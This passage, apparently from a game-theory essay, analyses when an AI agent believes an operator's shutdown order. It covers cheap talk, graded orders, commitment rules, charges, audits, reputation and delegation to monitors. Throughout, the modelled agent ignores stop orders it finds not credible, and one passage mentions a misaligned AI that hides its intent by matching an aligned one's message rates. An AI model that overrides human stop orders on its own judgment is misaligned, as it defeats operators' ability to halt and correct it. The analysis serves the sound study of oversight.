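So far the agent has known *p*, but in practice it may not know which operator is on duty. Suppose a nervous operator with a threshold of 0.2 and a reluctant one with a threshold of 0.6 take turns at random, and the agent's threshold is 0.7. If the agent knew that the reluctant operator had sent the order, it would expect harm of 0.8 and obey. If it knew that the nervous operator had sent it, it would expect harm of 0.6 and carry on.

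The nervous operator orders a stop in 80% of cases and the reluctant one in 40%, so two-thirds of all orders come from the nervous operator. When the agent doesn't know who gave an order, the expected harm is therefore (2/3) × 0.6 + (1/3) × 0.8, or about 0.67, and the agent carries on. Weighting the two operators equally would give 0.7, which would be just enough for the agent to stop.

This effect is general. If the principal's threshold has mean *m* and variance *v*, and doesn't depend on *h*, the expected harm after a stop order is

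(1 + *m*)/2 − *v*/(2(1 − *m*)).

After "carry on" it is *m*/2 + *v*/(2*m*). Uncertainty about the principal's threshold therefore makes both messages weaker than they would be if the threshold were known to be *m*, because stop orders come disproportionately from principals who stop too readily, and "carry on" messages from principals who worry too little.

The two operators have opposite interests in whether the agent knows who sent an order. If the agent's threshold were 0.65, it would obey every order from the unknown pair, including orders from the nervous operator that it would ignore if it knew the source. At 0.7, it ignores orders from the reluctant operator that it would obey if it knew the source. A login that the agent can verify helps the reluctant operator, but announcing "this is the reluctant operator" does not, because the nervous operator gains by typing the same words.

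Uncertainty about the sender's preferences can be more useful when the receiver has a range of actions. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) cites several models in which a decision maker who is unsure of an expert's preferences reacts less strongly to each message, which allows the expert to reveal more. An agent that can only stop or carry on has less room to moderate its reaction.

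### When the agent has evidence of its own

The migration agent might also run a spot check on the new database. Suppose the check fails 80% of the time when *h* is above 0.6 and 20% of the time otherwise. The principal's threshold is again 0.2, and the agent knows it.

| What the agent has to go on | Expected harm | Agent with *a* = 0.5 | Agent with *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order, with no spot check | 0.60 | Stops | Carries on |
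| A failed check, with no messages from the principal | 0.66 | Stops | Carries on |
| An order and a failed check | 0.72 | Stops | Stops |
| An order and a passed check | 0.48 | Carries on | Carries on |

The agent at 0.7 now stops only when it receives the order and the check fails, so the order, previously worthless to the principal, is worth 0.208 per job. The agent at 0.5 used to obey every order, but now it disobeys when the check passes, so the principal's average falls from 0.32 to 0.208. The principal's best policy does not change in either case, because the principal knows *h* exactly and, whenever it wants a stop, sending the order can only make one more likely.

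Evidence does more harm in Moreno de Barreda's model, where the decision maker chooses a point on a scale. In her opening example, the truth is 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability. The decision maker wants to match it, but the expert wants an action that is higher by ⅓. Each party's penalty is the squared distance between the action and their target. If the decision maker has no other information, the expert honestly reports whether the truth is 0, and the decision maker's average penalty is about 0.042. If the decision maker also has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, the expert reveals nothing, and the average penalty rises to about 0.071.

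The expert was honest about 0 only because exaggerating would have pushed the decision maker's action too high. A decision maker with her own signal corrects part of the exaggeration, which makes it safer to exaggerate. In a richer version of the model, with a small bias and normally distributed errors, she is better off without the signal unless it is fairly precise. A very risk-averse expert may instead reveal more when the decision maker has a signal, to reduce the uncertainty about how she will react.

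Ishida and Shimizu (2009), in *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, show that communication can break down even over a yes-or-no decision. Their sender, unlike the principal above, has only imperfect evidence. In shutdown terms, the sender is the principal, and stopping is the right choice half the time. Each party gains 1 if the agent chooses correctly, plus a small bonus if the agent chooses the action that party favours: stopping for the principal, carrying on for the agent. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and the principal's evidence is right 80% of the time. If the agent has no evidence of its own, the principal reports honestly and the agent follows its advice. If the agent's evidence is right more than about 77% of the time, their condition rules out any equilibrium in which the principal's report conveys information.

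Suppose the principal's evidence favours carrying on. If the agent's evidence does too, the agent carries on whatever the principal sends, so a false stop order changes the outcome only when the agent's evidence favours stopping. The two sources, which are almost equally accurate, then contradict each other, and carrying on is right only about 55% of the time. The bonus of 0.1 is therefore enough to make a false order worth sending. If the two sources were equally accurate, any bonus would be enough.

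An agent in this position can be better off without its own evidence. If it has a check that is right 78% of the time, it learns nothing from the principal and chooses correctly in 78% of cases, whereas without the check it would follow the principal and choose correctly in 80%. The agent gains this benefit only if it cannot consult the check and the principal knows that it cannot. A promise to ignore the result would not be enough, because the agent would want to look at it once an order arrived.

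## A graded stop order: how much detail can be believed

Many jobs can slow down without stopping. In the database migration, the agent might be copying a hundred tables at once, and the operator could tell it to pause five, half or all of them. A graded order could carry more information than a plain "stop", but it also gives the principal more room to exaggerate.

Sobel and Crawford built their model for choices like this, where the receiver picks a point on a scale. Let *x* be the share of the work that the agent would want to cut if it knew what the principal knows, from 0 (pause nothing) to 1 (stop everything). As in the yes-or-no model, only the principal knows *x*, and every value is equally likely. The principal always wants a somewhat larger cutback, *x* + *b*, where *b* is the bias. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the cutback it wants and the cutback that happens.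 When *x* is near 1, the principal's ideal cutback is more than a complete stop. Allowing this simplifies the algebra and doesn't change the boundaries below.

Take *b* = 0.05. If the agent believed every figure, a principal who saw *x* = 0.30 would order a cutback of 0.35. An agent that expected this would subtract 0.05, so the principal would order 0.40, and the agent would then have reason to subtract 0.10. Each adjustment prompts another, so exact figures are not credible for any positive bias, but ranges can be. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the principal reveals, in effect, only which of several intervals contains *x*.

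### How wide each grade has to be

Suppose orders come in *N* grades, and grade *i* covers the values of *x* between *t*ᵢ₋₁ and *t*ᵢ. The agent's best response to a grade is the midpoint of its range, because the average minimises the expected squared loss. The principal can therefore obtain *N* different levels of cutback, and it picks the one nearest to *x* + *b*. At the boundary between two grades, both levels must be equally near:

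*t*ᵢ + *b* = ½ [(*t*ᵢ₋₁ + *t*ᵢ)/2 + (*t*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ₊₁)/2].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*.

Each grade is 4*b* wider than the milder grade below it. A principal at the boundary leans towards the higher grade and refrains from overstating only because that grade would produce far more cutback than it wants.

If the mildest grade has width *w*, the widths are *w*, *w* + 4*b*, *w* + 8*b* and so on, and they must add up to 1:

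*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *w* has to be positive, *N* grades can be credible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

A stop order can have two believable grades only if the bias is below 1/4. At 1/4 or more, every equilibrium is a babbling one, and the agent cuts its work by half whatever the order. Ten grades require a bias below 1/180, or about half a percentage point of cutback.

When *b* = 0.05, three grades satisfy the condition (2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6), but four do not (2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2).

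| Grade | Range of *x* | Width | What the agent cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 to 2/15 | 0.13 | 7% |
| Moderate | 2/15 to 7/15 | 0.33 | 30% |
| Severe | 7/15 to 1 | 0.53 | 73% |

The most severe grade is the vaguest, covering more than half the scale. The agent never stops everything, even when *x* is 1 and both parties want it to, because the principal also says "severe" when *x* is 0.5. A fourth grade for real emergencies would not be credible.

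The orders are still useful. Without any message, the variance of *x* is 1/12, or 0.083, and this is also the agent's average loss. Three grades reduce it to 0.016. In general, the remaining variance is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3,

where the first term is what *N* equal grades would leave and the second is the price of making them unequal. The principal's average loss is this variance plus *b*².

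The same parties could also settle on two grades, or on one. Sobel and Crawford proved that before the principal learns *x*, both sides expect to do best with the largest possible number of grades. After learning *x*, the principal may prefer fewer. If *x* = 0.15, it wants a cutback of 0.20, which the milder of two grades would produce, whereas three grades would give it 0.30. This is a reason to agree on the scale before anything goes wrong.

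How much the principal can credibly tell the agent depends on the size of the bias relative to the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the agent already knows from its logs that *x* lies in a band 0.2 wide. A bias of 0.05 is a quarter of that band, so the principal can credibly tell it nothing more.

### When severe faults are rare

Mild faults are usually more common than disasters, so the assumption that every *x* is equally likely is doubtful. Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, worked out how the grades change for any smooth distribution when the bias is small. In the uniform case, the grade around *x* is roughly √(8*bx*) wide. With *b* = 0.005, this gives 0.20 for the top grade, and the exact figure is 0.19. Because of the square root, halving the width of the severe grades requires cutting the bias to a quarter of its value.

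If mild faults are more common than severe ones, the agent's best response to each grade is below the midpoint, which gives the principal more reason to exaggerate. By Dilmé's formula, if the mildest faults are eight times as common as the worst and the frequency falls at a constant percentage rate in between, the top grade is about 47% wider than in the uniform case. If severe faults are more common, the grades are more even in width.

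Dilmé also shows that reducing the bias at every level of *x* improves communication, but reducing it at only some levels can make communication worse. In one of his applications, a central bank's new governor is as strict as the old one about high inflation but more lenient about low inflation. The public may learn less from the new governor's announcements, even though the two sides disagree less. Training an agent to agree with its operators only about minor faults could likewise make their orders less informative.

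### Obeying instead of interpreting

The agent could also follow the order literally instead of interpreting it. The principal would then order *x* + *b*, and the agent would lose *b*² every time. At *b* = 0.05, that loss is 0.0025, less than a sixth of the 0.016 that the agent loses by interpreting.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, made this comparison for firms, but his terms are the reverse of those used here. His "principal" is the uninformed party that holds the right to decide, which corresponds to the agent receiving a shutdown order, and his better-informed "agent" corresponds to the operator. He found that the uninformed party does better by handing over the decision than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with that party's uncertainty.

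In the uniform model, the limit comes from the variance formula. With two or more grades, the formula's second term alone is at least *b*², which is the loss from obeying, so obeying is better whenever graded orders can convey anything. Once the bias reaches 1/4, interpreting the order is no better than ignoring it, which gives a loss of 1/12. Obeying still gives a smaller loss until *b*² reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29. The principal also gains from obedience, because it gets exactly the cutback it wants. It gains nothing from obedience to a yes-or-no order, since an informative one already gets it its preferred action every time.

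The difficulty is that the agent has to bind itself. When an order for 0.35 arrives, the agent can work out that *x* is 0.30, and it would rather cut 0.30. If it can do so, the principal will expect it and pad the next order, and they return to three grades. Dessein also considers a decision maker who hands over the choice but keeps a veto. The veto typically lowers the decision maker's own expected payoff unless the conflict is extreme.

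A binding rule can serve the agent slightly better than full obedience. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that when the bias is at most ½, the best rule for the uninformed party, even among rules that use chance, is to obey up to a ceiling of 1 − *b*. With *b* = 0.05, the agent would obey any order up to a 95% cutback and treat anything higher as 95%. An order at or above the ceiling means that *x* lies between 0.90 and 1, and 0.95 is the average of that range. The ceiling lowers the agent's average loss from 0.0025 to about 0.0023. It also rules out a complete stop, so a company that wants a working shutdown order would probably give up this small gain.

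### Orders that sometimes get lost

An order can convey more over an unreliable channel than over a perfect one. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds random errors to Crawford and Sobel's model. In its worked example the bias is 0.1, so a perfect channel supports two grades with a boundary at 0.3, and the agent's average loss is 0.0308.

Now suppose that one order in 126 is lost. Blume and colleagues replace failed messages with random ones, but they note that losing them gives the same result. The principal sends nothing when *x* is below 0.04, a moderate order when it is between 0.04 and 0.32, and a severe order above that. If an order arrives, the agent knows the range and cuts 18% for a moderate order or 66% for a severe one. If nothing arrives, *x* is most likely below 0.04, but an order may have been lost, so the agent cuts 10%.

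This precaution makes the third grade possible. In a perfect channel, the agent would respond to silence by cutting back only 2%, so a principal that saw *x* = 0.04 and wanted 14% would send the moderate order instead. With the precaution, silence leads to a cutback of 10% and the moderate order to 18%. Both are equally far from 14%, so the principal no longer gains by overstating. The finer grades alone would reduce the agent's loss from 0.0308 to 0.0280. Lost orders add about 0.0004, and the agent's inability to tell a lost order from deliberate silence adds about 0.0015, for a total of 0.0300.

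The improvement is small here, but noise also makes orders informative for biases between 1/4 and 1/2, where a perfect channel conveys nothing. At *b* = 0.3, it is best for about 13% of orders to be lost. The principal then sends an order whenever *x* is above 0.13, and the agent cuts 57% if it receives one and 30% if it does not. The agent's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.070.

Goltsman and colleagues reached the same figures by studying a mediator, a neutral third party that hears the principal's report and gives the agent a recommendation, which the agent may ignore. A mediator that only passed on or withheld information would add nothing, because the principal could do that itself. The best mediator has to randomise, and it reduces the agent's loss to *b*(1 − *b*)/3, which is also the lowest loss that noise can achieve. A mediator cannot help when the bias is above 1/2.

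The table compares the agent's average loss under each arrangement. Without any information it loses 0.083.

| Bias *b* | Credible grades | Interpreting a reliable order | Best mediator or best noise | Obeying fully | Obeying up to 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
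| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

For biases up to 1/8, the parties can do as well on their own as with the best mediator. Goltsman and colleagues show this with a two-round conversation devised by Krishna and Morgan. The principal first reports whether *x* is above some level, while both sides send random messages that together act as a lottery neither can rig. If *x* is above that level, the lottery determines whether the principal gives any more detail. For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds matches the mediator.

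These results don't justify making a stop button unreliable. The gains are averages under squared losses, and losing one order in eight could be disastrous if a single missed stop does irreversible damage. The noise also helps only if the principal cannot see that an order has gone missing, since otherwise it would resend the order. The more usable lesson is that an agent that knows its channel is imperfect should be somewhat cautious when it hears nothing, and that this caution makes the orders it does receive more informative.

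### Adding a number that is costly to misstate

Incident reports often combine a label such as "severe" with a score from a monitoring tool. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) models such a combination. The label is cheap talk, but the sender faces a penalty that grows as the number departs from an internal standard only the sender can see, such as a valuation model or an audit checklist. In the migration, the operator could call the damage anything it liked, but it would have to justify a damage score that differed from its own tool's reading, which may itself be wrong.

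The agent learns from the label which range *x* is in, then uses the number to refine its estimate within that range. The same number therefore means different things under different labels, much as a share analyst's price target means something different beside "buy" than beside "hold". In Bertomeu's model, the sender has to choose the label before it sees the reading.

Whether it helps to combine a label with a number depends on the bias. When the bias is small, both parties do better with the combination than with the number alone, because the number always includes the tool's errors. But when the bias is very small, they do better still with labels alone. Each label then covers a narrow range, so the number adds little information. The number also makes the higher label more attractive to a principal at the boundary between two labels. The labels have to become wider to remove that incentive,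 which loses more information than the number adds. At a moderate bias, the labels are so broad that the number is worth including. In an example with a bias of half a standard deviation, both parties do better with the combination than with either labels or the number alone.

Enforcing the standard more strictly can make the number less informative. Take a version in which the facts and the tool's errors are normally distributed, both with variance 1, and the penalty for misstating by a distance *d* is *cd*²/2. By Bertomeu's formulas, the variance of the facts that remains when the agent sees only the number is 0.05 when *c* is 0.25, 0.28 when *c* is 1 and 0.44 when *c* is 4. Under strict enforcement the operator repeats the tool's reading, errors included, while under looser enforcement it adjusts the number towards what it knows. The looser number is also exaggerated, but by a constant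 that the agent can subtract, so in this version the bias doesn't affect how much the agent learns.

This is costly for the principal, because it has to misstate the number by more. Bertomeu finds that as the cost per unit of misstatement approaches zero, the number can become almost perfectly informative, although at exactly zero the model becomes cheap talk again. This is compatible with Kartik's finding that a token amount of burned money changes little, because Kartik limits the total that the sender can spend. Bertomeu's sender exaggerates more as the unit cost falls, so its total cost does not disappear. Bertomeu's result also requires a scale with no upper limit, unlike a score out of ten.

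### Why yes or no resists exaggeration

Several operators may advise the agent at once. *Communication for Public Goods* (Kawamura, 2008) studies a decision maker who wants to satisfy a whole group, such as a teacher who asks students how fast to lecture. Suppose ten operators each tell the agent how far to cut back, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent aims for the average of what they want. If the agent believes the reports, an operator who wants 0.7 and expects the other nine to average 0.5 can expect a result of 0.52 from reporting honestly. Claiming to want 1 raises the expected result to 0.55, which is closer to what the operator wants. An operator who wants 0.3 has the same reason to claim 0. Moderate operators send extreme reports too, so the agent learns less from those reports.

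If each operator can say only whether it wants more than half or less than half, no operator can overstate how strongly it feels. Kawamura proved that an equilibrium with informative yes-or-no messages exists for any number of senders. In some settings, the most informative communication possible approaches a yes-or-no message as the group grows.

This protection works against exaggeration in both directions by people whose views the agent dilutes, but it does not remove a constant bias. A single principal who always wants 0.3 more cutback would answer "more than half" whatever it saw, and the agent would learn nothing.

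Limiting what the agent can do has a different effect from limiting what the principal can say. Suppose the bias is still 0.3, but the agent can only carry on in full or stop completely. The agent prefers to stop when *x* is above 0.5, and the principal prefers it to stop when *x* is above 0.2. With those thresholds, the agent in the yes-or-no model obeys. On this scale, an all-or-nothing order stays credible up to a bias of 1/2, twice the limit for a graded one.

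Cruder actions make the stop order credible, but they raise the agent's average loss to 0.173, about double the 0.083 it would lose by ignoring the principal and always cutting its work by half. The same change lowers the principal's average loss from 0.173 to 0.083. An agent that could run at half speed would therefore have no reason of its own to give up that option, even though the principal would want it to.

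## Announcing the shutdown rule in advance

If an agent ignores stop orders, the principal can promise to send fewer of them. In the yes-or-no model with *p* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.7, the agent ignores an order sent without such a promise because the average harm when the principal sends one is only 0.6. Suppose the principal commits, before the job starts, to ordering a stop only when *h* exceeds 0.4. The agent can then infer from an order that *h* is between 0.4 and 1, with an average of 0.7. This is just enough for the agent to obey, assuming it does so when indifferent.

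The principal now stops 60% of jobs and gains 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 on average from each stop, or 0.30 per job. It got nothing while the agent ignored its orders, and it would get 0.32 from an agent that always obeyed. The principal loses little by making the promise because it gives up stopping only in the cases between 0.2 and 0.4, where it has least to gain from stopping.

| Harm above which the principal promises to order a stop | Average harm behind an order | Does the agent obey? | Principal's gain per job | Agent's gain per job |
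|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | Just | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.275 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Yes | 0.195 | 0.045 |

### Why 0.4 is the best threshold for the principal

Economists call this kind of commitment *Bayesian persuasion*. The sender chooses how to reveal information before learning it, and cannot change the method afterwards. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates it with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the facts. The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three-sevenths of the innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows that the prosecutor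 designed the investigation to produce convictions.

A principal that wants stops can use the same method. The agent gains from stopping when harm is above 0.7, and those gains average 0.045 over all jobs. The principal can use them to offset the agent's losses from stops it would rather avoid. A stop at *h* = 0.6 leaves the agent 0.1 worse off and the principal 0.4 better off, while a stop at *h* = 0.3 leaves the agent 0.4 worse off and the principal only 0.1 better off. The principal should therefore lower the threshold from 0.7 until the agent's average loss from unwanted stops equals its average gain from the others. With a threshold of *t*, that loss is (0.7 − *t*)²/2, which reaches 0.045 at *t* = 0.4.

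The best threshold is 2*a* − 1 whenever the agent would ignore a bare order. For an agent with *a* = 0.8, the threshold is 0.6 and the principal gains 0.24. For one with *a* = 0.9, the threshold is 0.8 and the gain is 0.14. Cheap talk conveys no information to either agent. A binding rule benefits the principal as long as some level of harm would make the agent stop.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication can give the sender more than this kind of commitment. So 0.30 is the most this principal can get from any message while the agent remains free to ignore it. Commitment removes the babbling equilibrium too, because the rule fixes what an order means.

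The best rule is fragile because it leaves the agent with no gain. An agent whose threshold turns out to be 0.72 ignores every order sent under the 0.4 rule. A principal that is unsure of the agent's threshold could promise 0.45 instead, which persuades any agent with a threshold up to 0.725 and lowers the principal's gain only from 0.30 to 0.289.

Research on AI has mostly treated the AI as the sender. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study an AI that sees a string of bits and a human who tries to guess them. The AI wants the human to guess 1 as often as possible. When the AI chooses the signals that suit it best, the human scores at most one and a half times what they would have scored with no signal. This section reverses the roles, so the human sends the signal, a stop order, and the AI receives it.

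### The temptation to send one more order

Suppose the job is under way and the principal sees *h* = 0.3. It promised to stay silent, but stopping the job would gain it 0.1, and the agent would obey. If nothing enforces the promise, the principal sends the order, as it would for any harm between 0.2 and 0.4. An agent that foresees this again estimates the average harm behind an order at 0.6 and stops obeying.

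Cheating raises the principal's average only from 0.30 to 0.32, even while the agent still believes the principal, and the principal loses the whole 0.30 if the agent stops trusting it. But the principal decides job by job, after it has seen the harm, and a false order leaves it better off on each of those jobs.

Some institutions remove this choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention that American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and that major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. An operator could similarly lodge its monitoring script and threshold with an outside body before a migration starts. Without such an arrangement, the principal needs another way to stop itself from sending the extra orders.

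### Charging for orders

One substitute is a charge that the principal pays for each order, whether or not the agent obeys. If the charge is 0.2, the principal gains from an order only when *h* − 0.2 exceeds 0.2, so it sends one only when *h* is above 0.4. The agent can work this out, and it obeys. The principal stops the same jobs as under the binding rule, but it pays 0.2 on 60% of jobs, which leaves it with 0.18.

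A smaller charge has a proportionately smaller effect. With a charge of 0.1, an agent that always obeyed would receive orders whenever *h* was above 0.3, and the average harm of 0.65 would be too low to justify obeying. The parties can still reach an equilibrium in which the agent obeys half of all orders. Because each order is less likely to succeed, the principal again gives orders only when *h* is above 0.4, but its average payoff is just 0.09. As the charge approaches zero, so does the share of orders that the agent obeys. This agrees with Kartik's result that a very small capacity to burn money changes little.

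Kartik's paper on burned money corrects parts of Austen-Smith and Banks's *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2000) but confirms that a sender with enough to burn can reveal everything it knows. For the graded order with a bias of 0.05, his formula implies that the principal would burn 0.1*x* to make an exact figure credible. That averages 0.05 per job, about three times the 0.016 the principal loses by burning nothing and using three vague grades, so the principal is better off with the grades.

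An honest principal never pays a penalty for exaggeration, so the penalty is cheaper for it than burning money, which costs the same whatever the sender knows. Suppose an auditor checks one order in ten and fines the principal 2 if the harm would have been below 0.4. The expected fine of 0.2 is enough to offset the most the principal could gain by exaggerating, and an honest principal keeps the full 0.30. However, the auditor has to find out how much harm there would have been, which a flat charge does not require.

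In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2003) considers penalties that grow with the size of the lie, which might come from audits, the work of falsifying evidence or a person's dislike of lying. He finds that senders almost always exaggerate anyway, and that receivers take this into account.

The same thing happens with stop orders. Suppose the official standard is 0.6, and a principal that orders a stop below it incurs a penalty equal to the shortfall. At *h* = 0.5, the principal gains 0.3 from a stop and the penalty is 0.1, so it sends the order. At *h* = 0.4, the gain and the penalty are both 0.2, so the real threshold is 0.4. The agent obeys because it knows the official 0.6 is inflated. The penalties average 0.02 per job, so the principal keeps 0.28. If the official standard were 0.4, the principal would send orders down to 0.3, and the agent would stop believing them.

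### Protecting a reputation over many jobs

A principal that will need to send orders again has a reason to keep its word. Suppose that the harm becomes public after each job. Agents obey until they discover an order sent when *h* was below 0.4, and after that they ignore all orders. The *discount factor* δ is the weight that the principal gives to the next job relative to the current one. A false order gains the principal at most 0.2 now, while keeping the promise preserves an average of 0.30 on every later job. The principal therefore keeps it if

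0.30 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.2,

which requires δ to be at least 0.4. Stricter promises need more patience, because they create larger temptations and protect a smaller gain. A threshold of 0.5 requires a discount factor of about 0.52, and a threshold of 0.7 requires about 0.72.

If δ is at least two-thirds, agents can deter the principal from cheating by ignoring its orders on a single job rather than forever. Even this punishment is dangerous in a shutdown setting, since that job may be the one where the damage is worst.

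*Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) applies the same reasoning to a construction firm that recommends projects to a succession of mayors. Each mayor serves one term but can see every earlier recommendation and how the project turned out. AI agents that start each job with no memory of the last could be in the mayors' position, provided they can read a reliable log of past orders and past harm.

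That log is hard to compile because the harm never happens if the agent obeys, so someone has to establish what would have happened otherwise. In the database migration, an engineer can inspect the partly copied records the next morning, but other stops may leave nothing to inspect. The required discount factor rises from 0.4 to 0.57 if a false order is discovered only half the time, and to 0.87 if it is discovered one time in ten.

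*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a party that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. People build credibility by giving accurate and valuable information over time, and the paper describes when they gain by exploiting it. In the calculation above, with δ = 0.9, future trust is worth 2.7 to the principal, while the largest temptation on an ordinary job is 0.2. If the stakes are more than 13.5 times as large, the principal gains more from sending a false order than it loses in future trust. A long record of honest orders about small jobs is therefore weak evidence that an order about a very large one is honest.

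#### Rules that involve chance

Repetition works less well when the best rule is partly random. In the migration example, the agent ignored orders when the probability of slight damage was 40% and that of bad damage was 5%. A principal that could bind itself to a rule would order a stop on every night with bad damage and on 15 out of 16 nights with slight damage. This rule would barely satisfy the agent, and the principal would gain 2.55 hours a night compared with always carrying on.

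Without a binding promise, nobody can tell from one order on a slightly damaged night whether the principal followed the rule. Agents would have to punish some orders that the rule allows, and Best and Quigley show that these punishments cancel the whole benefit of the random orders. The best the principal can then do is order stops only on badly damaged nights, which gains it 1.8 hours.

One proposed remedy is called a "Coin and Cup". Each night the principal would privately draw a number from 1 to 16, and on a slightly damaged night it would stay silent only if the number was 16. A sealed record would reveal the number after the agent had acted, so anyone could check whether the principal had followed the rule. Existing cryptographic tools can produce such a record.

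#### Counting orders

Agents may be able to detect that the principal has broken its rule by counting its orders, without learning the harm. Under the 0.4 rule, the principal orders a stop on 60% of jobs. If it starts ordering stops for every harm above 0.2, the rate rises to 80%, and agents with a long enough record will notice. To keep the rate at 60%, the principal would have to drop one order about severe harm for each extra order about mild harm. This would leave it worse off, because it gains more from a stop when the harm is greater.

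Lin and Liu (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Credible Persuasion*. They call a rule credible if the sender cannot gain by departing from it without changing how often each message is sent. In one of their examples, a school wants employers to hire all its students but gains more from placing the good ones. It would not gain by swapping grades between strong and weak students, so publishing the grade distribution is enough to keep it honest. A used-car dealer, by contrast, gains more by keeping good cars than by keeping bad ones, and so would pass bad cars and fail an equal number of good ones. Buyers who see only the pass rate therefore learn nothing from the dealer's ratings.

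Some operators may resemble the dealer. Suppose an operator wants to free the server for colleagues, but caused the worst damage and expects that stopping the job would expose this. The operator would rather stop the job on nights with little damage, and could do so while giving the same number of orders. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a similar problem in delegating to an AI whose alignment is unknown. In the model, a misaligned AI sends each message as often as an aligned one would, but in response to different facts.

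Counting is also reliable only if the distribution of harm stays the same. In a month with unusually bad data, an honest principal would exceed 60% and appear to be cheating.

### Giving the trigger to a third party

The principal could also delegate the decision, for example to an automated monitor that measures the harm and sends the shutdown order whenever the harm exceeds 0.4. This would secure the full 0.30, as long as the principal could neither send orders itself nor adjust the monitor during the job. The monitor would need its own access to the records, because if it relied on the principal's report, a principal that saw harm of 0.3 would report 0.5 to trigger a shutdown.

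Someone who dislikes stoppages more than the principal does can be given control of shutdown without having to promise anything. The agent with a threshold of 0.7 obeys orders from anyone whose own threshold is 0.4 or higher. A principal with a threshold of 0.2 could therefore appoint a duty officer with a threshold of 0.4, who would order stops in exactly the right cases just by following their own preferences. An officer with a threshold of 0.5 would still secure 0.275 for the principal. The arrangement fails if the principal can put pressure on the officer, because the agent would again suspect that orders reflect the principal's threshold.

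*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents might serve as commitment devices, because they can carry out actions that depend on complex conditions. It also warns that commitments can prevent people from changing course when the stakes are high, and can make extortion easier. A monitor that nobody can override would stop even a sound migration if a faulty sensor triggered it.

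### Binding the agent instead

The agent could make the commitment instead. If it bound itself to obey every order, the principal would gain 0.32 per job, slightly more than any rule for sending orders can achieve. The agent would lose 0.08 per job, because it would often have to stop when it would rather carry on. It has no reason to accept this without something in return, and repeated interaction cannot enforce the commitment, because the agent would prefer to go back to babbling. For an AI agent, whoever builds or deploys it would have to make the commitment.

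Obedience within limits is easier for the agent to accept. Suppose the agent promises to obey no more than 60 shutdown orders in every 100 jobs. The principal then has a reason to save its orders for the worst cases, roughly those with harm above 0.4, and the agent breaks even. With a limit of 30 orders, the principal would use them only when harm was above about 0.7, and the agent would gain 0.045 per job, the most it could get from any rule. However, because jobs arrive one after another, the principal may use up its quota early, and the agent would then have to ignore an order about the most serious fault.

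Economists study such limits as delegation problems, in which a party with the right to decide lets a better-informed party choose, but only from a permitted set of decisions. In *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019) trace this work to Holmström (1984) and discuss how Alonso and Matouschek (2008) applied it to a regulator that doesn't know a monopoly's costs. When demand is linear and the distribution of possible costs has a single peak, the best policy is a price cap, below which the monopoly may charge what it likes. The monopoly wants prices that are too high, so the regulator needs to limit only high prices. The rule of obeying a graded order up to a ceiling has the same form, because the principal is always biased towards a larger cutback.

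Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk prove that limiting what a party may do and limiting what it may know are mathematically equivalent problems, once the decisions in one take the place of the facts in the other. The two limits can still produce different results for the same parties. Suppose someone wants to match a cutback to the true need, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If they learn only whether the need is above 1/3, they choose a cutback of 2/3 when it is and 1/6 when it isn't. If they know the need exactly but may choose only those two cutbacks, they choose the larger one only when the need is above 5/12. In this example, a company that replaces a two-grade warning with two permitted responses will get the smaller cutback instead of the larger one when the need is between 1/3 and 5/12.

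Dessein's comparison favoured obedience over interpretation when the bias was small, but it assumed that the informed party loses nothing by exaggerating. Kartik finds in his main example that if the informed party loses enough by lying, the uninformed party can do better by listening to reports and keeping the decision than by delegating it, however large the conflict of interest. An agent is therefore less likely to need a binding rule of obedience where audits already lead to penalties for overstating the harm.

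### What the other party has to observe

Under each arrangement, the other party has to trust something other than the order, and must be able to check it. The figures below are for the agent with a threshold of 0.7 and assume that each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | Principal's gain per job | What others must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Binding 0.4 rule | 0.30 | The agent must see the rule and know that the principal cannot break it |
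| Charge of 0.2 per order | 0.18 | The agent must know that the principal really pays, with no refund |
| Penalty for falling short of an official 0.6 | 0.28 | An auditor must learn the harm, and the agent must know that the penalties are real |
| Reputation | 0.30 | Later agents must see past orders and the harm behind them |
| Count of orders | 0.30 | The agent must see the order rate over many jobs and know what the principal gains from stops |
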